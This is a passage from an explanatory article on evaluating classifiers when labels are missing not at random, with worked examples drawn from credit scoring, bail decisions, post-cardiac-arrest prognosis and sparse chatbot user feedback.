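A scorecard trained on accepted applicants had an actual AUC of about 0.80 on the random group. Random guessing would get 0.50, so an error of 0.123 is about two fifths of the scorecard's improvement over chance. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so the different default rates cannot explain the error. The people within each class must also differ between the accepted applicants and the random group. For example, accepted defaulters are the ones the earlier scorecard had rated as safe.

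An AUC of 0.80 measured on 1,967 loans has a standard error of about 0.01, by a standard approximation. The Bayesian method's error of 0.011 is therefore about the smallest this sample could detect.

The gap was much wider in a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, in which 70 percent of applicants would default. A simulated lender accepted 15 percent of each batch of applicants and retrained its scorecard on them. The default rate among the safest 20 to 40 percent appeared to be 1.4 percent when measured on accepted applicants, but it was 21 percent when measured on all applicants. Part of the reason is that the accepted applicants were already roughly the safest 15 percent, so the safest 20 to 40 percent of them are only the safest 3 to 6 percent of all applicants. Also, if only 30 percent of applicants would repay, a lender that accepts up to 40 percent has to take some defaulters. These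 rates imply that even a perfect scorecard would average a default rate of about 7 percent across the 20 to 40 percent range.

Performance on accepted applicants is also a poor guide for choosing between scorecards. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained versions of one scorecard with different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted applicants and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so choosing the version that did best on accepted applicants was about as good as choosing at random.

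### Drawing labels for the rejected

The Bayesian method fills in the missing labels many times over:

1. Build a test set of accepted applicants, with their labels, and rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which the lender accepts and rejects people.
2. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, taken from the score that led to the rejection or from a scorecard the lender used earlier.
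3. Draw a label for each rejected applicant with that probability. Someone with a probability of 0.8 becomes a "defaulter" in about four draws out of five.
4. Compute the metric on the completed test set as if every label were real.
5. Keep drawing new labels and recomputing, and average the results until another draw hardly changes the average.

A test set built from Monedo's raw totals would contain too many accepted applicants and make lending look safer than it is. The data contain more than two accepted applicants for each rejected one, but Monedo accepted only 20 to 40 percent of applicants. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the combined default rate would be only 58 percent, compared with 66 percent in the random group. At Monedo's real acceptance rate, the random group's figure implies that between 73 and 84 percent of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

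Each draw yields a complete set of labels, so the method works for any metric, including F1. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply and the old scorecard accepts 300, of whom 117 default. A new scorecard flags 113 of the accepted applicants and 600 of the 700 rejected ones. The old scores average 0.80 for the rejected applicants the new scorecard flags and 0.55 for the other 100.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1, default |
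|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70 | 43 | 47 | 140 | 0.609 |
| Rejected, average draw | 480 | 120 | 55 | 45 | 0.846 |
| All applicants | 550 | 163 | 102 | 185 | 0.806 |

A draw with ten more defaulters among the flagged applicants and five fewer among the others gives an F1 of 0.818. Most draws give an F1 between 0.79 and 0.82, and the average over many draws is about 0.81. This spread comes only from the random drawing and doesn't show whether the old scores are right.

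Adjusting the F1 on accepted applicants for prevalence would not have recovered the F1 on all applicants. At the overall default rate of 65.2 percent, the adjusted score is 0.694, while the F1 on all applicants is 0.806. The remaining gap arises because the new scorecard catches 84 percent of all defaulters but only 60 percent of those among accepted applicants. It also flags 47 percent of all repayers, compared with 23 percent of accepted ones. Even 0.806 isn't impressive, since always predicting default would get 0.789.

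### When the earlier scores are wrong

The estimate can only be as good as the probabilities used to draw the labels. The table shows the invented example recalculated under different assumptions about the 700 rejected applicants.

| Assumption about rejected applicants | F1, default | F1, repay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities (0.80 and 0.55) | 0.806 | 0.583 |
| Left out of the test | 0.609 | 0.757 |
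| Probabilities 10 points too low | 0.757 | 0.553 |
| Probabilities 10 points too high | 0.850 | 0.619 |
| Right on average, but the same for everyone | 0.774 | 0.515 |
| Same default rate as accepted applicants | 0.551 | 0.448 |
| Everyone defaults | 0.876 | 0.596 |

Moderately wrong scores for the rejected applicants still give a much better estimate than leaving those applicants out. In the example, the only assumption that does worse than ignoring them is that they default as rarely as the accepted ones. Kozodoi and colleagues also found that wrong scores helped when they flipped labels at random or shifted all the probabilities up or down in their simulation, and even badly corrupted scores were better than none. The method also lost accuracy when the simulated lender overrode its scorecard using a fact missing from the data, but it still came closer to the truth than the alternatives.

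The drawn labels also favour the scorecard that supplied the probabilities. Among rejected applicants, no other scorecard can on average rank these labels better, because they are random draws from that scorecard's own predictions. A lender that draws labels from its current scorecard therefore gives it an advantage over a new one. Scores from an independent source, such as a credit bureau, would be fairer. In the simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues drew the labels from the tested scorecard's own scores, after calibrating them. That may be partly why the method reduced the error in the estimated default rate among the safest applicants only from 0.201 to 0.093.

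A lender can also report a range. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assumes a limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded features, and calculates the highest and lowest risk that fit the data. The same method works with the old scores. If the true odds of default are between half and twice what the old scores imply, a probability of 0.80 becomes a range from 0.67 to 0.89, and F1 for default in the example lies between 0.72 and 0.86.

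### Why reweighting did little

Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, so it works only if some applicants of every kind were accepted. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, and an automated cutoff can exclude whole kinds of applicant. In the simulation, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one feature, although applicants overall were most concentrated in that range.

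The weights are also hard to estimate. After dropping near-duplicates, Kozodoi and colleagues still had 1,549 features. Their best version used a decision tree to sort applicants into at most 100 groups and gave everyone in a group the same weight. They also capped the weights. Reweighting slightly reduced the error in the default rate among the safest applicants, plausibly because the accepted group contains many similar people.

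Doubly robust estimation did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants on both measures it could be applied to. It has to predict how wrong the scorecard is about each rejected applicant, but it has no outcomes for rejected applicants to learn from.

Another statistical remedy relies on a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that predicts repayment but has no influence of its own on who gets a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger data set and found no usable shadow variable in either. Lenders will use any fact that helps them predict repayment when they decide on a loan, so such a fact does influence who gets one.

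### Labels for testing and labels for training

Lenders have long guessed labels for rejected applicants to train better scorecards, a practice known as reject inference. Guessed labels are less useful for training than for testing. On Monedo's data, treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter cut the trained scorecard's AUC from 0.80 to 0.67, while Kozodoi and colleagues' method, which labels only the rejected applicants it can classify with high confidence, raised it from 0.80 to 0.82. In their simulation, labelling everyone made the training data resemble the whole population, but the best scorecards came from labelling only about 3 to 9 percent of the rejected applicants. The method in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) similarly labels only the rejected applicants who most resemble accepted ones.

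The difference makes sense because in testing, wrong labels in opposite directions largely cancel if the probabilities are right on average, but in training each one can make the scorecard learn a false pattern. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Fighting sampling bias*, the journal version of the Monedo study, that better training could raise the return by up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent, and better evaluation by up to 5.76 cents. The second figure applies if the lender uses the evaluation to choose what share of applicants to accept.

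### Scorecards that seem to improve

Retraining on accepted applicants can make a scorecard look better every year. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulates a bank that starts with a random group of clients and then adds only the applicants its model accepts, and compares it with a bank that learns everyone's outcome. At the first bank, accuracy usually fell slightly, but recall rose steadily and precision held or improved, so an outside observer would probably conclude that the model was getting better.

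Recall here is the share of repayers whom the model accepts. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so its count of false negatives stays the same while its count of true positives grows. Suppose it starts with 400 true positives and 100 false negatives, a recall of 0.80. After another 600 accepted clients repay, the recall calculated from its records rises to 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, even if the model still rejects one repayer in five.

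*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, reports that recall collapses under such retraining while accuracy improves. This seems to be recall for defaulters, since the researchers link its fall to a declining ability to screen defaulters out. If so, the two studies' findings on recall are compatible, but readers can tell only if they know which class each study counts as positive.

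### What a random sample costs

Approving people at random means lending to many who will not repay. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33 percent, so each repaid loan earns about $65. If the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, each default costs about $155. With 66 percent defaulting, a random approval loses $80 on average, and Monedo's 1,967 random approvals would have lost about $158,000. Monedo would have approved some of these people anyway. If it would have rejected 70 percent of the 1,967, the loans to those it would have rejected account for roughly $146,000 of the loss.

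These figures are rough. The loan terms come from American statistics and may not fit Monedo. On those terms, Monedo's ordinary loans, 39 percent of which defaulted, would also have lost money.

The benefit is easier to overstate than the cost. At most 5.76 cents per dollar is about $22 per loan, so a sample that improved the choice of acceptance rate by that much would pay for itself after roughly 7,000 loans. (The preprint also reports a gain of $29.27 per loan, which is more than its own maximum of 5.67 cents per dollar allows.)

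A smaller sample may be enough. In the invented example, shifting all the probabilities by 10 points changed F1 for default by about 0.05, which was more than the change from ignoring differences between rejected applicants. A lender can correct the overall level of the probabilities by approving a few of the people it would otherwise reject. With about 270 such loans, it could estimate the default rate of this group to within five percentage points, at a cost of around $28,000 on the same assumptions. It could then use the old scores to estimate the differences between individuals, and use the loans to check whether those scores rank rejected applicants correctly.

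Scarone and Baeza-Yates's 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. Approving 2 to 5 percent of rejected applicants was enough to reveal how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. They used three public loan data sets, at least two of which consist mostly of people who repaid, so an extra approval was less likely to end in default than at Monedo. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of the rejected applicants, but approving some improved the ability to screen out defaulters.

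A lender can learn more from each label by choosing which applicants to approve. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how uncertain their outcome is and how much it would change the measured loss, relative to the cost of finding out. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments, revealing about 16 percent of them in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty about a classifier's largest losses, compared with 16 percent when the cases were chosen at random. But the estimate for everyone else still depends on the assumed limit on the odds. A random sample doesn't need that assumption, so a lender that doubts its old scores should approve at least some of the applicants it would otherwise reject, chosen at random.

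## Bail: when the decision-maker saw more than the record

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. New York law requires the judge to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. A developer who trains a classifier to make the same prediction has labels only for the defendants whom judges released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for such cases.

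Evaluating a classifier is harder for bail than for lending at Monedo, where a program made every approval from recorded data. A judge meets the defendant and may notice things that nobody writes down. In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical records. The judge sees that some have relatives in the courtroom and releases 60 defendants, of whom 6 fail to appear. Of the 40 whom the judge detains, 16 would have failed to appear, so the true rate is 22 percent. Reweighting, which counts each released defendant 100/60 times, gives 10 percent, and so does imputing outcomes from released defendants with the same record. More records of this kind would not help, because nothing in them separates the 40 from the 60. These labels are missing not at random. Drawing the missing labels repeatedly, as with rejected loan applicants, would require probabilities that reflect what the judge saw.

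De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if judges use nothing beyond the record. For example, if all judges detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no labeled cases of that kind to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in a bad outcome as the label where experts consistently agree to refuse release. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but it hides any mistake they all make.

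### Contraction, step by step

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others and does not guess any missing labels. In this invented example, each judge hears 1,000 cases.

1. Find the most lenient judge, who released 900 defendants. Of these, 90 failed to appear.
2. Choose a stricter release rate for the comparison, say 80 percent. This means 200 detentions, and the lenient judge has already made 100 of them.
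3. Rank the 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk and remove the riskiest 100, as if the model had detained them.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 800 and divide by all 1,000 cases. If 35 of the 100 removed defendants had failed to appear, 55 failures remain and the failure rate is 5.5 percent.
5. Compare this with a judge who really released 80 percent. If 70 of that judge's defendants failed to appear, the failure rate is 7.0 percent, and the model did better.

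With N cases, n releases and a target release rate r, the model removes n − rN people from the released group. The calculation uses only recorded outcomes, so it does not depend on what the judges saw.

The court must assign cases to judges randomly or nearly so, because the comparison is unfair if the lenient judge gets lower-risk defendants. The judges must also differ in leniency, and the method cannot evaluate release rates above the most lenient judge's 90 percent. Small samples make the comparison less reliable. The gap between 5.5 and 7.0 percent is only 1.4 standard errors with 1,000 cases per judge, compared with 3.1 with 5,000.

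A less obvious limitation is that contraction evaluates the lenient judge and the model together, because it keeps the judge's 100 detentions and uses the model only to add more. Suppose that the model alone would release 30 of those 100 people and instead detain the next 30 on its list, 9 of whom failed to appear. That would leave 46 known failures, plus between 0 and 30 among the people it would newly release. The model's own failure rate could then be anywhere from 4.6 to 7.6 percent, which might be worse than the stricter judge's.

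### New York's judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the same idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They explain that which judge hears a case depends essentially on who is working at the time. Among cases from the same borough, courthouse, weekday and year, they found no apparent link between defendants' recorded characteristics and the judge's leniency.

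Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 percent. Jailing the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures to appear by 32.9 percent. The judges could also have achieved their 18.7 percent reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more defendants instead of 13.0. Their extra detentions came from all levels of predicted risk. The second most lenient fifth could have taken all of theirs from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

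These results could be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, since the model starts from their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence against this.

Their larger estimates need stronger assumptions. They calculate that if the model made every decision, about 25 percent fewer defendants would fail to appear at the same release rate, or the city could jail about 42 percent fewer people with no more failures to appear. But this policy would release people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to impute those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This is the step that went wrong in the example of the 100 defendants. The researchers report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about unrecorded factors.

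They also checked whether the judges' unrecorded information was useful. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the record, then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real ones, so the unrecorded factors made the judges' decisions worse overall. If those factors were pure noise, labels would be missing at random and reweighting could work. But the comparison doesn't show that they were pure noise, because they could include useful information that the noise outweighed.

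### Why contraction gives no recall or F1

Both scores depend on how many defendants would fail to appear if released, which is unknown for the 100 people the lenient judge detained. The table gives the scores if none of those 100 would have failed to appear and if all of them would have, treating detention as a prediction that the defendant would fail to appear.

| At a release rate of 80 percent | None of the 100 would have failed | All 100 would have failed |
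|---|---|---|
| Recall, model | 35/90 = 0.39 | 135/190 = 0.71 |
| F1, model | 70/290 = 0.24 | 270/390 = 0.69 |
| F1, stricter judge | 40/290 = 0.14 | 240/390 = 0.62 |

The model's F1 could be almost anything between 0.24 and 0.69, but it is higher than the judge's in both columns. F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number detained and the number who would fail. At the same release rate and with random assignment, both numbers are the same for the model and the judge, apart from chance, so whichever has the lower failure rate also has the higher F1. Contraction can therefore rank the two by F1 at a given release rate, but it doesn't give either score.

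Decisions at different release rates need a statement about costs. Let a needless detention be l times as bad as a failure to appear. D’Amour explains a result from Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), which in this case means that

difference in cost = (1 + l) × difference in failure rate − l × difference in release rate.

Replacing the lenient judge with the model at 80 percent lowers the failure rate by 0.035 and the release rate by 0.10, so the loss changes by −0.035 + 0.065l. The stricter policy is better only if a needless detention is less than about 0.54 times as bad as a missed court date. The unknown outcomes of the 100 do not affect this figure, because both policies detain them.

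### The range without any assumption

A developer who wants the model's accuracy or F1 on everybody cannot avoid the missing labels. In another invented example, judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants. Among the released, the model has 60 true positives, 40 false positives, 80 false negatives and 520 true negatives, with "fails to appear" as the positive class. It also flags 150 of the 300 detained. Let a be the number of these 150 who would have failed to appear, and b the number among the 150 it did not flag. Then

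F1 = 2(60 + a) / (390 + a + b), and accuracy = (730 + a − b) / 1,000.

Both are highest when a = 150 and b = 0, which is the optimistic bound of Dervovic and Cashmore, and lowest when a = 0 and b = 150.

| Score | The 700 released | Lowest for all 1,000 | Highest for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| F1, fails to appear | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
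| Macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The range for accuracy is always as wide as the share of missing labels, here 30 points. F1 has a range of 56 points because the positive class is small and the detained defendants could more than double it. At both extremes, 290 of the 1,000 would fail to appear, so always predicting failure would get an F1 of 0.45. The model's F1 may be far above or far below that, and a larger sample from the same judges would not show which.

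Assumptions about the judges narrow the range. One is that labels are missing at random given the model's flag. If so, detained defendants would fail at the same rate as released defendants with the same flag status, which gives a = 90, b = 20 and an F1 of exactly 0.60. A weaker assumption is that the detained would fail at least as often as the released in each group. Then a is between 90 and 150, b is between 20 and 150, and F1 is between 0.48 and 0.75.

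Comparing the model with the judges requires less information than measuring the model's accuracy. Both would detain the 150 flagged people in jail, so they make the same errors on that group. As D'Amour notes, the only uncertain cases are people the judges detained and the model would release. If b of the 150 unflagged detainees would have failed to appear, the model's accuracy minus the judges' accuracy is (170 − 2b)/1,000. The model is therefore more accurate if b is less than 85, which is 57 percent of the group and more than four times the rate among the unflagged defendants whom judges released. Many readers would conclude that the model is probably more accurate than the judges, even though its own accuracy is uncertain by 30 points.

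### Combining several judges

In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023; presented at ICML 2025), Chen, Li and Mao describe contraction as heuristic and ask what can be established from several judges' records. They treat the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, one that affects who gets a label but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose judge A heard the cases of the 1,000 defendants above, and the court randomly assigned 1,000 similar cases to judge B and another 1,000 to judge C. The model flags 250 defendants in each group.

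| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 | 720 |
| Flagged and released: failed / appeared | 60 / 40 | 110 / 90 | 30 / 60 |
| Unflagged and released: failed / appeared | 80 / 520 | 110 / 590 | 30 / 600 |
| Flagged who would fail, of 250 | 60–210 | 110–160 | 30–190 |
| Unflagged who would fail, of 750 | 80–230 | 110–160 | 30–150 |

For each judge, the lowest possible number of defendants who would fail to appear is the number of recorded failures. The highest possible number includes everyone except those who were released and appeared. Random assignment makes the true numbers the same for all three judges, apart from chance, so they must lie within every judge's range. That leaves 110 to 160 for the flagged defendants and 110 to 150 for the unflagged. F1 is then between 0.43 and 0.62, and accuracy between 0.71 and 0.80.

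Nearly all of this tightening comes from the records of Judge B, the most lenient. Judge C released fewer people but recognised those who would appear so well that C's records lower one upper limit from 160 to 150. D'Amour describes the same advantage in Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, which gives tighter limits than a comparison with the most lenient judge alone.

Chen and colleagues compute such limits for people with the same recorded features and prove that they are as narrow as the data allow without further assumptions. They assume that judges are randomly assigned and differ in their decisions, and that every kind of defendant, including kinds that only a judge could recognise, has some chance of release.

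An exact answer needs much more. With two judges, Chen and colleagues' formula for the share of people who would fail is

(difference in recorded failures per case) / (difference in release rates).

This is the failure rate among the extra people whom the more lenient judge released, and the formula applies it to everybody. Doing so is valid only if the unrecorded factors that make judges respond differently to a defendant are uncorrelated with those that affect the outcome. That holds, for example, if the record contains everything that predicts the outcome, or if all judges give the same additive weight to what they see. Chen and colleagues think this assumption is often implausible. It fails in the invented example, where Judge B released 100 more unflagged people than A and had 30 more failures among them. The formula therefore implies that 30 percent of the unflagged, or 225 of 750,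 would fail, but B's records show that at most 160 could.

Chen and colleagues also use the limits to train classifiers, choosing the one with the smallest worst-case error. They took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers who partly relied on an unrecorded factor, and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. The method based on limits predicted better than the one based on the exact formula, even in the simulation designed to make the formula valid. They suggest the formula did worse because it divides one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable. The limits method's advantage over training on labelled loans alone grew as the unrecorded factor became more influential.

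### Finding a better model without the missing labels

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another algorithm would be better than the one in use, a question that regulators and courts face in discrimination cases. They compare algorithms on accuracy for each of two groups and on the gap between the groups in the share of people flagged. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no other can improve on one of these measures without doing worse on another. Only the accuracy measures require labels.

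With no assumption about why labels are missing, any unlabelled defendant might have had either outcome. Liu and colleagues show that the hardest case for a challenger is when every missing label is assumed to match the existing algorithm's decision. A challenger that improves accuracy for both groups in that case, without widening the gap in flags, will do so whatever the true labels are. They also show how to construct the challenger with the largest guaranteed improvement.

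Suppose that, within a single group, a new model is right about 20 more of the 700 released defendants than the old one and disagrees with it about 12 of the 300 detained. Even if the old model is right about all 12, the new one is right about 8 more people overall, so it is more accurate. If they disagree about 30 of the detained, the new model could be behind by 10, and the data do not show which is more accurate. The rule does not carry over directly to F1, because F1 is a ratio and not an average of separate losses.

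Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier exactly, including for other measures of loss, if labels are missing at random and every kind of person has at least some minimum chance of getting a label. Human judges are likely to violate the first condition, and automated cutoffs like Monedo's can violate the second. Even the result that makes no assumptions about selection requires that each outcome be on file for some people of every recorded kind. The October 2026 draft contains no application to real data.

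### Experts' guesses after cardiac arrest

When no decision-maker was lenient enough to reveal the missing outcomes, researchers can ask experts what would probably have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients treated at one hospital centre after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered well. The other 1,429 had their treatment withdrawn or limited, or died of another complication, before anyone could tell whether they would have recovered.

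Three to five experts reviewed a summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, from no chance to more likely than not, and the researchers converted these to probabilities and averaged them. A common alternative is to label all patients whose treatment was stopped as unable to recover, but a classifier trained on those labels largely learns when doctors stop treatment.

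They then scored each model with AUC and the Brier score on patients with known outcomes, and with the average distance between its probability and the experts' on the rest.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
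| Neural network, strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Decision trees, trained on both | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |

The models rank patients about equally well by AUC, but their probabilities are very different. The network trained only on known outcomes gave the uncertain patients far higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The strongly adjusted network agreed with the experts mostly by predicting low chances for everybody. Its Brier score of 0.407 is much worse than the 0.218 from giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68 percent chance of recovery (author's calculation). The moderately adjusted network also scores slightly worse than 0.218. The decision trees score better than 0.218 and are still much closer to the experts than the network trained only on known outcomes.

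Matching the experts' guesses does not show that a model is accurate, since nobody will ever learn whether those guesses were right. The experts sometimes disagreed about whether a patient's chance was above 1 percent, a level that can affect whether treatment continues. They may also share the pessimism that led the treating doctors to stop. If so, a model that matches them will repeat that pessimism, and the data will not include the patients who could have proved them wrong.

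## Feedback that users leave in conversations with chatbots

Chatbot users see every reply and choose whether to label it, whereas a judge's or lender's decisions determine which cases can get a label. Most users leave no feedback. Because the quality of a reply can affect whether a user gives feedback on it, labels are usually missing not at random.

### How few replies get a rating

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 developers at Google sent about 36,000 messages to an internal coding assistant in nine weeks of 2025. They rated only about 200 of its replies (0.6 percent) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People rated replies more often on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31 percent of BlenderBot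 3's users left ratings, but they liked only 2.3 percent of the replies and disliked 2.2 percent.

This nearly even split is weak evidence of how many replies users liked. Three paid raters judged each reply in samples of the replies that users had rated and those they had not. The last row combines the four reasons users could give for a thumbs-down.

| User's reaction | Replies | Good, according to paid raters |
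|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down | 55,798 | 48.8% |

If the samples are representative, users rated 6.8 percent of the replies that the paid raters considered bad and 3.3 percent of the good ones. Bad replies were therefore about twice as likely to get a rating, but only about 6 percent of them got a thumbs-down. Nearly half of the thumbs-downs went to replies that the paid raters considered good, perhaps because the raters could not tell what the user had wanted.

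Users disliked 52 percent of the replies they rated, so a classifier that always answers "dissatisfied" would get an F1 of 0.68 on those replies. The paid raters' judgments imply that about 18 percent of all replies are bad, so the same classifier would get an F1 of 0.31 across all of them.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, avoided this problem in a study of Microsoft's Copilot by drawing two samples of 100,000 conversations, one from all conversations and one from those with a thumbs rating. They used the rated sample only to see which kinds of work users were happy with. They also had a language model judge whether each conversation completed the user's task, which gives a label for every conversation. Across types of work, the two measures correlated above 0.75. Agreement on single conversations was much weaker. In a separate check on other chat logs, Cohen's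 kappa was 0.29 and 0.12 between the model and each of two people, and 0.25 between the two people.

### Correcting the mix of topics

If users rate some topics more often than others, a developer can weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the ratings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) sets this out formally. Let topic c have n_c of the N interactions and m_c ratings, y_c of them positive. The estimated share of good replies is then

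Σ (n_c / N) × (y_c / m_c).

The paper assumes that dissatisfied users respond more often. However, its formula is valid only if, within each topic, users are equally likely to respond to good and bad replies. Both can be true only if bad replies are concentrated in topics where all users respond more often.

A hypothetical chatbot gives 4,000 replies about code, 70 percent of them good, and 6,000 about recipes, 95 percent of them good. Overall, 85 percent of its replies are good.

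| Who responds | Ratings on code (up / down) | Ratings on recipes (up / down) | Good, unweighted | Good, weighted by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of users on code, 1% on recipes | 140 / 60 | 57 / 3 | 75.8% | 85.0% |
| Dissatisfied users three times as often as satisfied ones | 84 / 108 | 57 / 9 | 54.7% | 69.3% |

The correction is exact in the first row but removes only about half of the error in the second, and the rest cannot be detected from the ratings. Xu and colleagues' figures do not show whether BlenderBot's users rated bad replies more often within each topic or only overall. An operator could find out by having paid raters judge rated and unrated replies on the same topic.

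### Asking "Did I answer your question?"

Park and colleagues had Amazon's Alexa ask users for feedback after 0.01 percent of eligible requests, chosen at random. They kept the rate low because frequent questions annoy people, and still collected 1.3 million labels. Asking at random reaches users who would never have pressed a feedback button, which removes one source of bias, but it still misses users who interrupt Alexa or give no clear answer.

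Park and colleagues therefore rebuilt their test set to match live traffic, using labels from trained annotators where users' answers were unavailable. For example, if a type of request should supply 1,000 test cases, users interrupt 20 percent of such requests, and 35 percent of the others get neither a yes nor a no, the test set would contain 200 annotated cases with an interruption, 280 annotated cases without a clear answer, and 520 cases with the user's label. These rates are invented, though the second is close to Alexa's. Types of request for which Alexa never asked the question get only annotators' labels.

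On this test set, a model trained on annotators' labels had an F1 of 0.581, with dissatisfied users as the positive class. Combining it with a model trained on users' answers raised F1 to 0.687 and recall from 0.466 to 0.599. Part of the gain may have arisen because the second model was trained on the same kind of label that it was tested on.

The combined system also used a user's answer as its prediction whenever there was one. These predictions are correct by definition, because the same answer is the test label. This made no difference at an answer rate of 0.01 percent, but Park and colleagues also simulated a rate of 10 percent. Adding the answers to the annotator-trained model then raised F1 from 0.581 to 0.620, although the model had not improved. A fair test of a classifier leaves out the cases whose labels it was given.

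### Complaints and praise in users' own words

Many users who never press a thumbs button comment on a reply in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of the developers' messages and found that about 7 percent were negative and 1 percent positive, 13 times as many signals as the thumbs provided. They suggest that complaints outnumber praise because a user has to explain what went wrong to get a better reply, while a satisfied user has no need to comment.

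Nam and colleagues checked 50 messages from each class by hand and agreed with the model on 85 percent of the negative ones, 75 percent of the neutral ones and 69 percent of the positive ones. Errors in the neutral class matter most because it is so large. If a quarter of the roughly 27,000 neutral messages are wrongly labelled, and a third of those are really complaints, the method misses about half of all complaints. It is better suited to finding examples of problems than to measuring how common they are, and Nam and colleagues recommend using it that way.

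Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied written feedback in two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, from a service that offered free access to GPT models in return for the logs. They labelled the user's messages in 109 conversations as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. Their broad definition of negative feedback includes rephrasing a request and asking for a missing detail, such as an axis label on a graph.

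Their published counts, added up over both collections, show that feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on.

| User's message | With feedback | All labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 73 | 108 | 68% |
| Third | 50 | 62 | 81% |
| Fourth | 39 | 46 | 85% |
| Fifth or later | 109 | 111 | 98% |
| All | 271 | 327 | 83% |

Nearly all the feedback that users leave in conversations with chatbots is negative. Users who are happy with the first answer often leave, so an unusually large share of those in long conversations have not yet got what they wanted. A test set made of written feedback over-represents these users.

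### One prompt, two test sets

Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to find the feedback in a conversation. They tested the prompt on hand-picked LMSYS messages that an earlier project had labelled as feedback, and on their own set, in which every message after the first has a label. Accuracy was 81.1 percent on the hand-picked set and 41.6 percent on the fully labelled one. By their counts, a classifier that always answered "feedback" would have been right on 271 of the 327 messages in the fully labelled set, or 83 percent.

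The precision and recall they report are for the "feedback" class, not averages over both classes. Their appendix also gives the shares of true and false positives and negatives, which are consistent with whole numbers of messages, so we can calculate F1 for both classes.

| | Hand-picked set | Fully labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback found | 74 of 107 | 66 of 184 |
| False alarms | 0 of 68 | 42 of 90 |
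| Accuracy | 0.811 | 0.416 |
| F1, feedback | 0.818 | 0.452 |
| F1, no feedback | 0.805 | 0.375 |
| Macro F1 | 0.811 | 0.414 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.846 | 0.446 |
| Accuracy, always "feedback" | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| F1 for feedback, always "feedback" | 0.759 | 0.803 |

On the fully labelled set, the prompt flagged 36 percent of the messages with feedback and 47 percent of those without, so it was no better than guessing. Its macro F1 was slightly higher than the 0.402 from always answering "feedback", but only because a constant answer has an F1 of zero on the other class.

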